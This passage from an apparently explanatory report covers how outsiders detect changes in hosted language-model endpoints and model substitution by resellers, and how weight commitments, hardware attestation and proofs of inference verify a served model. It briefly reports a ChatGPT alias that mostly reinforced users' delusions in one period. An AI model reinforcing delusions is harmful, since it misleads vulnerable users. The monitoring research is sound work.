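Leshin and colleagues use the same prompts for every endpoint and keep using them after a change. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests spread over a fixed set of prompts. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts have similar lists. The collection of embeddings is the endpoint's behavioural fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the system computes for each prompt

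S = 2 · (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers),

and adds up the results. This is almost the statistic from Model Equality Testing, with distances in place of similarities. A permutation test gives the p-value, and the system then combines the p-values from successive fingerprints, as explained below.

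The method needs only text, but it sends many requests. Leshin and colleagues don't give a price. If each request used ten tokens of input and five of output at GPT-4.1's prices, a fingerprint would cost about 7 cents, and taking one every four hours would cost about $160 a year.

To test the system, they hosted models themselves, took a fingerprint every hour, and then made one change without adjusting the monitor. They tried a different model family, a newer version, different software to run the same model, and 8-bit rounding. The monitor detected each of these at the next fingerprint, but it took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each change triggered exactly one alarm.

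In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies that hosted the open-weight model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. The endpoint run by Moonshot, which developed the model, was completely stable. At DeepInfra, nearly every new fingerprint triggered an alarm. This was more likely because DeepInfra spread requests over machines with different hardware or software, in shifting proportions, than because it replaced the model every few hours. The permutation test treats the answers in a fingerprint as independent draws from one distribution. If most requests in one batch reach one type of machine and most in the next batch reach another, the test will report a change. Leshin and colleagues warn that such variation makes it hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is "always somewhat unstable".

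The monitor had one clear success in December 2025, when it reported a change at the hosting company Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched to a different hardware supplier.

Other fingerprints use different features of the text. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares the distributions of linguistic and psychological features in generated text. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". The answers aren't random, and different models favor different ones. Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. A full fingerprint in four languages cost 21 cents per model on average. Bruckner designed the method to identify models and hasn't measured how much a fingerprint drifts over several months, so it isn't yet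 clear how well it would work as a long-term monitor.

### False alarms from repeated testing

A test at the 1% level has a one in a hundred chance of raising a false alarm on an unchanged endpoint. That rate is acceptable for a single test, but a monitor that runs every hour performs 8,760 tests a year and will raise about 88 false alarms per unchanged endpoint, or more than 16,000 across 189 of them. If successive tests share some of their data, as they did in the log-probability study, the false alarms tend to cluster, but the expected number is the same.

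One way to reduce false alarms is to make each test stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, each hourly test would have to use a level of 0.05/8,760, or about 0.0000057. A permutation test can reach that level only with enough data. With ten answers on each side, there are 184,756 ways to divide them, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.000011, and even a complete replacement of the model would not trigger the alarm. With 24 answers on each side, the smallest possible p-value is low enough, but the monitor would have to run hundreds of thousands of shuffles per test or estimate the p-value in some other way.

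Statisticians who study this problem usually treat monitoring as a single procedure instead of a series of separate tests. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the time of the alarm as

τ = the first time t at which W_t > b,

where *W_t* sums up the evidence collected so far and *b* is a threshold. A higher *b* means fewer false alarms but a longer delay before the monitor reports a real change. The three field studies each handled this trade-off differently.

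The log-probability study by Chauvin and colleagues uses a threshold of 12 standard deviations, which S would practically never exceed by chance if it followed a normal distribution. But S may not be normally distributed, and an endpoint with occasional extreme values could exceed the threshold without a lasting change. The threshold is a sensible filter, but its false-alarm rate is unknown. The four-day rule in the B3IT study protects against brief disturbances, but it also delays every report by at least four days and ignores any shorter change. It would probably have missed OpenAI's flawed GPT-4o update of April 2025, which was in full service for about three days.

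Leshin and colleagues use e-values, the same kind of running bet that Li used to detect changes in a judge. The bets keep the risk of a false alarm below a fixed limit, however often someone checks the result. Evidence from small differences can also add up over many fingerprints, which is how the system eventually detected the slight drop in temperature. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline and the betting starts again. The limit on false alarms depends on valid p-values, so it doesn't apply to an endpoint like DeepInfra's, where the answers weren't independent.

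A monitor set up to avoid false alarms can easily miss real changes. Li also tried Page–Hinkley, a standard method for detecting a shift in an average, on the slightly more lenient judge described earlier. After careful calibration, it kept false alarms within the limit but detected the real change only 8% of the time. It also needed separate data from periods known to have no changes, which someone monitoring a provider's endpoint may not have.

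### What to do with an alarm

An alarm doesn't show what caused a change. At Together AI the cause was a different model, and at Parasail it was new hardware. At Chutes, one of the 37 changes in the log-probability study replaced the reported tokens but none of their probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens. Users would care about some of these changes much more than others, but they all caused the same kind of alarm.

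For open-weight models, comparing several hosts can narrow down the cause of a change. Leshin and colleagues compute each host's distance from the pooled answers of all the others and divide it by the median distance. If one host's ratio suddenly doubles while the others stay the same, that host has changed something. The ratio doesn't show whether the host changed the weights, the software or the chips. This comparison isn't possible for a closed model with a single provider.

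An alarm doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse, and a larger statistic doesn't necessarily mean greater harm. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The distance explained only 39% of the variation in those differences (R² = 0.392). For example, one version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote incorrect code and another wrote nonsense. Their answers were very far apart, but both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems.

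The cheap monitors are most useful for deciding when to run an expensive test, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest. A company could spend a few dollars a year on hourly checks and run its full set of quality tests only after an alarm. It should read the contract first, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid using the service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes".

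The company also has to start saving the system's answers before the first alarm. A paired comparison needs the old and new systems' answers to the same questions, so a company that starts saving answers after the alarm can measure only later changes.

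## Checking that a provider serves the model it names

An endpoint can pass every check for change and still serve the wrong model. If a hosting company advertises a full-precision Llama model but runs a 4-bit copy from the first day, a monitor that compares today's answers with last week's won't detect the substitution, because the copy stays the same. Someone has to compare the endpoint with the model it names, as Gao and colleagues did for hosted Llama models.

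### What an auditor can compare the endpoint with

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a two-sample test that compares the provider's answers with answers from the advertised model. The auditor therefore needs a source of answers known to come from that model.

Published weights are the best reference for checking a provider's model. The auditor can run them at a known precision and with known settings, and collect as many answers and log probabilities as the budget allows. If the provider's outputs clearly differ from these, the provider is serving a different model or running the right one differently.

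For a closed model, the auditor has to collect reference answers from the developer's own endpoint. This is enough to check a reseller, but the auditor has to trust the developer and can't see what precision the model runs at or whether it has been given hidden instructions. If the developer updates the model after the auditor collects the reference answers, an honest reseller will fail the test.

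Outsiders have no reference to compare the developer's own endpoint against. They can monitor it for changes, but they can't check whether it serves the real GPT-5.6 Sol, because the name refers to whatever OpenAI serves under it. Asking the model what it is helps little. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models identity questions 500 times each, and the answers gave only the model family and developer. Direct questions about size or precision got a correct answer less than 5% of the time.

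### Evidence from answers

Cai and colleagues focused on a hard-to-detect substitute, the same model with its weights rounded to 8 bits. They trained classifiers to distinguish the original from the rounded copy, using 10,000 answers from each version of four models. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had distinguished different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of one series about 80% of the time.

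Model Equality Testing detected the rounding less than 20% of the time on the smaller models, usually only slightly more often than it would raise a false alarm. It did better on larger models.

Log probabilities are stronger evidence, but auditors can't always get them. In March 2025, 7 of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned some. OpenAI was among those that returned the most, giving them for the 20 most likely tokens. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models and that Anthropic has never offered them.

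Substituting a completely different model is much easier to detect. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a cheap test for relays, services that resell access to many companies' models. It uses five prompts that each ask for a choice from a short list, such as a number or a colour. The auditor sends each prompt 1,000 times to the official endpoint, once, and keeps the counts. Each audit then sends each prompt 50 times to the relay, 250 requests in all. For every prompt, the test computes Pearson's chi-squared statistic,

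S = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count,

where the sum runs over both endpoints and all the answers, and the expected counts assume that both endpoints choose in the same proportions. Suppose the official model picks blue in 600 of 1,000 answers and the relay picks it in 15 of 50. In the combined answers, blue has a share of 58.6%, so an honest relay should have picked it about 29 times. S comes to 17.7, and chance alone would produce a value that large less than once in 10,000 audits.

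The five prompts give five p-values, which the test combines with the formulas

T = (1/5) · Σ_j tan(π · (1/2 − p_j)), combined p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π.

The tangent becomes very large as a p-value approaches zero, so one prompt with a very small p-value can outweigh four uninformative ones. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005, whereas their plain average would be 0.4.

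Miao and colleagues tested 16 models. Each took a turn as the advertised model, while the relay served either that model or one of the other 15. They report detailed results for four of them: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash. With 250 requests, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four. An audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, and the reference answers cost 6 to 96 cents. With only 50 requests, the test was right 91.5% of the time for GLM and 97.8% for DeepSeek.

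The same counts can identify the substitute. In simulations with five answers per prompt, the closest match among the 15 candidates was correct 98% of the time. Some relays openly send part of their traffic to a fallback model when they are busy, and the test can estimate what share. When traffic was split evenly between the two models, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000.

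The main weakness of these audits is that they can mistake changed settings for a changed model. Miao and colleagues kept the correct model but altered the system prompt, output format or sampling settings in 26 ways. Claude passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, but DeepSeek failed nearly every audit after moderate changes, such as a request for direct answers. A failed audit is therefore good evidence that the relay doesn't reproduce the official endpoint, but weaker evidence that it swapped the model.

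### What auditors found at resellers

Miao and colleagues tested only endpoints where they knew which model was running. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined services on the market that resell closed models without documenting where they send requests. It found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

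They then tested eight models at each of three popular services with LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and looks for the closest match in a library of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model, and another three matched the right model unusually poorly. GPT-4o-mini at one service looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-5 at two services looked like GLM-4-9B, a similarly small model.

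LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest samples and missed 5% of substitutions on endpoints that Zhang and colleagues set up themselves, so random error alone is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. But four of the mismatches don't look like fraud. In those, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller wouldn't save money by making that switch. They could be errors by LLMmap, or old names that the reseller had pointed to newer models.

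A match doesn't guarantee the same quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly on Google's endpoint and only about 37% at each of the three resellers, yet LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. A lower reasoning setting or a tight output limit could cause this drop even if the resellers serve the right weights. The three services also agreed with the official answers at almost exactly the same rate, so they may have bought access from the same supplier, though Zhang and colleagues say the scores can't establish the cause.

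Benchmark scores can miss a substitution, too. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. The gap was much wider on competition mathematics, where they scored 3.3% and 14.4%.

A provider that expects a test can weaken any evidence drawn from outputs alone. Stronger checks need the provider's cooperation, starting with a public record of which weights it claims to use.

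### Committing to weights

The simplest record is a hash, a short string that a standard function computes from a file. Changing a single weight in the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the weights are public, anyone can download them, compute the hash and compare it with the recorded one.

A developer can also commit to secret weights. It picks a long random number *r*, keeps it private, and publishes

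C = H(r, W),

where *H* is the hash function and *W* the weights. The developer can't later pass off other weights as the committed ones, because they would give a different C. Outsiders learn nothing useful from C. Without *r*, even someone with a leaked copy of the weights couldn't confirm that it was the right one. The developer can later open the commitment to a trusted auditor by showing *r* and *W*, or prove facts about *W* without showing either.

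Such proofs need a commitment that the developer can open in parts. A common design is a Merkle tree, which splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes them again until only one, the root, remains. With about a million blocks, 20 further hashes are enough to check a block against the published root.

The developer must make a new commitment for every version of the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proving how a model was trained, reports that this takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about 15 hours for a model with 400 billion. Anthropic's newer system, FlashProve, needs about 39 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip for a model of that size, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. That is little time for a release every few months.

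A commitment alone doesn't connect the weights to any answer. The provider could sign a receipt with each reply, stating that the committed model wrote it. A customer could then use the receipt to hold the provider accountable if the statement was found to be false. But the receipt comes from the party whose honesty is in question, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*.

### Hardware attestation

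With hardware attestation, the chip rather than the provider signs the statement of which model is running. Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. The program can hash the model's weights as it loads them and add that hash to the signed report. A user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the published ones. The report should also contain a public encryption key whose private key exists only inside the protected area, so that the user knows the replies come from that machine.

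Instead of the provider's word, the user has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. That trust is harder to justify because the chip often sits in the provider's building. Someone also has to have read the program, because a hash proves very little if nobody knows what the code does.

Cai and colleagues judge that attestation has a lower performance overhead than cryptographic proofs, because the chip does the ordinary calculation and the extra work is mostly encryption. The bigger obstacle is that attestation depends on particular hardware. Song notes that a scheme built on confidential GPUs doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic serves Claude on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips, so it could attest only part of its traffic this way. The attestation report also covers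 only what runs inside the protected area. If the router, the filters or the software that adds the system prompt run elsewhere, the provider can change them without affecting the signed hashes.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. The provider runs the model and produces a file showing that the committed weights turn a given input into a given output. Anyone can check the file with far less work than running the model takes.

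Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows how this is possible. To check a claim that A · B = C, the checker can pick a random vector *r* and test whether

A · (B · r) = C · r.

For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. If C is wrong, nearly every *r* exposes the error, provided the numbers in *r* come from a large enough range. Modern proof systems apply a similar idea to every step of the model, and the checker gets the few facts it needs about the weights from the commitment. The random choices come from a hash of everything the provider has already fixed, so the provider can't pick ones that would hide an error.

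Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which Anthropic built with academic cryptographers. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. One H100 produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

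The same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a system for open-weight models:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | about 19 MB | 106–477 MiB |
| Time to check on a CPU | about 17 seconds | 19–56 seconds |
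| Keeps the weights secret | yes | no |

The two proving ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is faster. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal secret weights. FlashProve hides the weights with randomness that its proofs gradually use up, so one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

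Both systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, and rounding in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can produce more than one. But the whole-number version's output sometimes differs from the original's. For Qwen2.5-32B, its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. A provider that serves the original but proves the whole-number version will sometimes be unable to prove an answer it gave honestly.

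A proof may also cover less of the reply than a user would assume. According to Solberg, who promotes a competing system, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the most likely next token after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. It doesn't check the random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short still passes. Sable checks every token, the sampling and where the reply ends. Both systems require the checker to know the input, which is a problem if the input includes a secret system prompt.

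Song's FlashProve-Next, an independent project despite its name, is an attempt to close these gaps. The provider commits to the weights, number format, hidden prompts and sampling rule, then serves the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Afterwards, the provider proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct within rounding error. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is (1 − σ)^k. At the default of σ = 0.5, Song uses 105 checks for each of three parts of the process, to keep the total risk below 2⁻⁴⁰ even if a dishonest provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts.

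The default setting thus guarantees only that less than half of the work was wrong. Lowering that limit from half to a tenth takes 2,073 checks instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving. Separate models that filter or summarise the answers need their own commitments. The full system is far from ready for large models, since one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU.

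Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers of a calculation and reveals a few of them. For Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system, zkLLM. But the method relies on different models producing clearly different intermediate numbers, and each proof reveals some of the weights. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead compresses the intermediate numbers into a short fingerprint. The auditor has to run the same weights on the same input to check the fingerprint, so ordinary customers of a closed model can't do it.

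Proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times the normal amount of computation, so providers are unlikely to prove every one. A provider could prove a random sample instead, as long as it has to fix its replies before it learns which ones the customer will pick. Proving one reply in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to the provider's total computation. If 5% of replies came from the wrong model, about 60 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching at least one, which would take roughly 60,000 replies.

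## Making comparisons that others can reproduce

Proofs of inference still take too much computation for everyday use, so researchers who compare hosted models need simpler ways to make their results checkable. The records they need to keep depend on whether another team may want to recompute the scores from the saved answers, rerun the test on the same version of the model, or find out whether the conclusion also holds for a later version.

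Recomputing a result takes only the saved answers, the scoring program and the verdicts of any human or AI judges. It works even if the provider has since updated or retired the model, and it lets researchers correct flawed scoring. For example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou rescored GPT-4's programs after critics pointed out that formatting marks had made them fail. But recomputing can't show whether the answers were typical of the model, or whether they came from that model.

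To rerun a test, a team needs the same version of the model. If the original researchers used an alias, they lose access to the version they tested when the provider points the alias to another one, unless the tested version also has its own name. Once the provider retires a version, nobody outside the company can rerun the test on it unless the weights are public.

Anyone can test a study's conclusion on a later version of the model if the researchers published their prompts and scoring rules. A different result on the later version doesn't refute the first one. Kirgis and colleagues found that gpt-5-chat-latest mostly reinforced delusions in August 2025 and mostly pushed back on them in October, and both findings can be correct.

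### What providers promise about fixed versions

Anthropic makes the most precise promise. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and any new version gets a new ID. IDs since the 4.6 generation have no dates, but Anthropic states that a name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. For some earlier models, undated names such as claude-sonnet-4-5 were aliases.

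Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. Anthropic says a change to this infrastructure is the most likely cause of unexpected differences under a stable ID, and describes the differences as occasional and minor. Still, a classifier can block an answer, and the sampling logic picks every token, so a fixed ID doesn't guarantee a fixed distribution of answers.

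OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent, but it lists only an undated name, as does the page for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI seems to have stopped dating the names of its main models after GPT-5.5. Its list of accepted names includes gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but the names for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 have no dates. OpenAI's *API Overview* warns that behaviour may change between snapshots and advises developers to use pinned versions and run their own evaluations.

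Google makes the weakest promise. Its documentation from July 2026 distinguishes stable, preview, latest and experimental names. A "latest" name is an alias, and Google promises two weeks' notice by email before moving it. A stable name refers to a specific model, which "usually" doesn't change. The documentation gives gemini-3.5-flash as an example of a stable name, but on 8 October Google announced in its changelog that all requests sent to that name now went to a newer model, gemini-3.6-flash.

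A researcher who reran an old script with gemini-3.5-flash would therefore get a full set of answers and no error, and could easily report a successful rerun on a model that was no longer there. OpenAI and Anthropic make requests to a retired model fail, which is less convenient for a business but much safer for a researcher. These are some recent retirements, with dates from the two companies' documentation and, for Google, from its changelog and the copy in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*:

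| Name | Announced | Takes effect | Notice | Later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | fail |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | fail |
| claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | fail |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | go to gemini-3.8-flash |
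| gemini-4-argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days | go to gemini-4-carbon |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | none in the changelog | go to gemini-3.8-flash |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. It may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting three months' notice, and OpenAI's retirement schedule doesn't explain why. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Google began redirecting the name gemini-3.7-flash only eight weeks after releasing the model.

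An independent team that has never used a model may be unable to check a result that the original researchers could still rerun, because a provider can close a model to new users before retiring it. On 18 September, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. It said then that it wasn't retiring the models, but six weeks later it announced that it would retire two of them, gemini-2.5-pro and gemini-2.5-flash. On Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, Google blocks new access to a stable model one month before retirement.

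Settings can disappear as well. Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature other than the default, and the API version of 21 October 2026 removes the setting for all of them. Google deprecated its temperature setting in July. A team repeating a study that used a temperature of 0.1, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did, can't use that setting on the latest Claude models.

Replies contain some useful identifiers. In OpenAI's older chat interface, a reply includes the model name, the time and sometimes a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced it. A user can also send a seed, a number meant to make the random choice of tokens repeatable. OpenAI says the outputs should be mostly identical if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, but it doesn't guarantee this.

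A new fingerprint doesn't prove that a model was updated. In the forum thread *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a user sent four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo and got one fingerprint three times and another once, presumably because OpenAI was running two configurations side by side. Fingerprints are still worth saving, because someone can later check whether answers with different fingerprints also got different scores. OpenAI may also remove the seed parameter, which a user in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* found marked as deprecated in the older interface and missing from the newer one.

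### Old models with new scores

Companies face a similar problem when they compare a new model with its predecessors. OpenAI's August 2026 system card gives scores for the latest versions of earlier models. OpenAI warns readers not to compare the card's results directly with scores in older cards, because its policies, graders, data and other measurement details change over time.

Rerunning the older models, or baselines, is good practice. If the old and new models answer the same questions and the same grader applies the same rules, a stricter grader can't make the new model look worse by comparison. This can happen when new scores are compared with numbers from last year's card. The test itself may also have changed. In July, for example, OpenAI merged its "harassment" test into its "hate" test and renamed "violence" as "gore". Someone who followed "hate" from card to card would have been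 comparing two different tests.

But the result then depends on which version of the old model serves as the baseline. The August card's separate scores for the versions of GPT-5.5 Instant show how much this matters. The scores below are the percentages of responses that didn't break OpenAI's rules, on deliberately difficult prompts:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
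|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| Gore | 60.4 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Self-harm, in simulated conversations | 83.9 | 96.7 | 90.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than the original GPT-5.5 Instant on all three tests but lower than the June update. OpenAI compares it with the June update, which ChatGPT users had until then, and reports the drop in scores. That is the right baseline for showing what changed for users that day. A reader who had only the launch scores of GPT-5.5 Instant would have expected an improvement.

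It is less clear which version of GPT-5.5 Instant the health results cover. Their table has one column for the model, which could be the original, as in the other tables, or the June update, as the general note suggests.

Rerunning baselines also leaves readers unable to tell why an old model's score changed. Suppose a model scores 90% in its launch card and 85% under the same name in the next card. The company may have changed the model, the test may have become harder, or both. The new comparison is fair either way, but to show what caused the drop, the company would have to run the new test on the original version, or apply the new grader to the original answers, and publish both scores.

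It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion when comparing scores from two of OpenAI's cards. On HealthBench Professional, a test of health advice for clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 in the July card, and a different model with the same name scored 54.0 in the August card. The August model may be worse at this task, but it is designed for quick chats, and OpenAI may have tested it with less reasoning. The test may also have changed. The cards don't compare the two models under the same conditions, so readers can't tell which of these caused the 6.5-point gap.

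A changed test can also make a prediction impossible to check. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used simulated conversations to estimate how often the model would break its content rules in real use. By July 2026, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it said checking those estimates fairly was infeasible. It could have checked them if it had run the old simulation alongside the new one for one release.

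### Comparing two hosted models

Suppose a team compares two hosted models on 1,000 questions, running model A on Monday and Tuesday and model B on Thursday and Friday. On Wednesday, the team's software starts cutting off long answers, which would lower either model's score by 6 points. Only B is affected, because A's run has already finished. If B were truly 3 points better than A, it would appear to be 3 points worse.

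The team can avoid this by interleaving the runs. It sends each question to A and B within a minute of each other, in random order, and spreads the 1,000 questions over five days. The fault then lowers both scores by the same amount and leaves B's lead at 3 points. If one model changes during the week, the team may see this in its daily scores, but only if the change is large, because with 200 questions a day and an accuracy of 80%, one day's score has a standard error of 2.8 points.

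The team should also send every question to a frozen open-weight model on its own machine. This control should go through the same test software and grader as A and B. After the fifth day, the team sends all 1,000 questions to A and the control once more. If *A₁* and *A₂* are A's scores in the first and second runs, and *C₁* and *C₂* are the control's, then

D = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

is the change in A beyond any change in the test. Leaving chance aside, the results might look like this:

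| What happened between the runs | A₁ | A₂ | C₁ | C₂ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Model A changed | 80 | 74 | 70 | 70 | −6 |
| The test changed | 80 | 74 | 70 | 64 | 0 |
| Both changed | 80 | 74 | 70 | 67 | −3 |

A's score drops by 6 points in each of the last three rows, so a team without a control would blame the provider in all three. Even with a control, a team would have missed the drop if it had not run A a second time.

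The paired formula from repeated tests shows how large D must be to count as evidence. Suppose that in the second row A gets 80 questions right only the first time and 20 only the second time, while the control gets 30 right only the first time and 30 only the second. The standard errors are 0.98 points for A's change, 0.77 for the control's, and therefore about 1.25 for D. The 95% interval for A's drop relative to the control runs from about 3.5 to 8.5 points. A drop that large is hard to explain by chance, but the same design would often miss a drop of 2 points, and a team that finds no change should report that limitation.

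If the control's score also falls, the team can look for the cause by running A's first set of saved answers through the current grader. If those answers now score 74 instead of 80, the grader has changed. If they still score 80, the problem is in how the software sends the questions or receives the answers.

The control works only if a change in the test affects it about as much as it affects A. A new length limit might lower A's score by 6 points because its answers are long, but lower a terse control's score by only 1. D would then be −5, and A would wrongly appear to have changed. The saved replies would reveal this mistake because OpenAI's chat interface, for example, reports whether each answer ended naturally or hit the limit. The second run also provides no information about B, so a team that can afford it should repeat B as well. If B is not repeated, the design needs 3,000 paid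 requests instead of the 2,000 in the obvious plan.

For every request, the team should save the exact input, the full answer, the time, the model name both as requested and as returned, and any fingerprint or request ID. It should also save all the settings, including those left at their defaults, because defaults differ between models. In OpenAI's chat interface, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning unless the user asks for it, while earlier reasoning models default to medium effort. Someone who switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 without setting the effort would have compared medium reasoning with none.

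It also helps to record the number of reasoning tokens, which the same interface reports with each reply. If that number halves while the questions and effort setting stay the same, the provider has probably changed something, even if accuracy is not yet affected.

The published result should give each score with its version and date, much as Arena adds dates to moving aliases. For the second row of the table, that would be "A, 2–6 November: 80%; A, 9 November: 74%; B, 2–6 November: 83%". Averaging A's two runs to 77% would describe neither version. The first week's comparison is still valid for that week, even though B's lead over the current A may be much larger.

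### Hosted models in published research

In March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, a model that wrote code, that it would end access in three days. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody would be able to reproduce the results of about a hundred papers that had used Codex. After complaints, OpenAI kept the model available to researchers who applied for access. Six months' notice is much better than three days, but many papers take longer than six months to get through peer review.

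Some researchers concluded that science should rely on open models. Anna Rogers and colleagues argued in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023) that reviewers shouldn't demand comparisons with a model that is neither open nor reasonably reproducible. Outsiders also don't know which texts a company used to train a closed model, so they can't rule out that the training data included the test questions. Palmer, Smith and Spirling took the milder position in *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification* (2024) that researchers may use a closed model if they explain why they need it.

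The main argument for studying hosted models anyway is that people use them. Kirgis and colleagues could not have answered their question about ChatGPT by testing an open-weight model instead or by waiting for ChatGPT to stop changing.

The right choice of model depends on the study. If a researcher only needs a language model as a tool, such as for sorting 50,000 newspaper articles by topic, an open-weight model that does the job well enough is better, because another team can repeat the whole analysis years later. If the study is about a product, a dated result may be the best anyone can get. Nobody can rerun last year's opinion polls either, but they are still useful if the pollsters published the dates, questions and answers.

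Comparisons that use open-weight models can still be hard to reproduce. Researchers who use a model through a hosting company can encounter changes like those Chauvin and colleagues detected at such companies. To make a rerun possible, they have to record which weights they used, ideally with a hash, as well as the software and number precision. Large models also need hardware that many universities can't afford, so only a few groups may be able to repeat the work.

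A more modest request is that providers keep old versions available. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user asked for a dated version of gpt-5-chat-latest, the alias that Kirgis and colleagues tested. The user didn't mind OpenAI keeping the system prompt secret and wanted only a snapshot that wouldn't change "out from under published results".

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them for "ongoing and comparative studies", and says it retires them to free capacity for new ones. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has given no date. OpenAI may let developers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, and refers them to its sales team.

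## What audits and laws require when a model is updated

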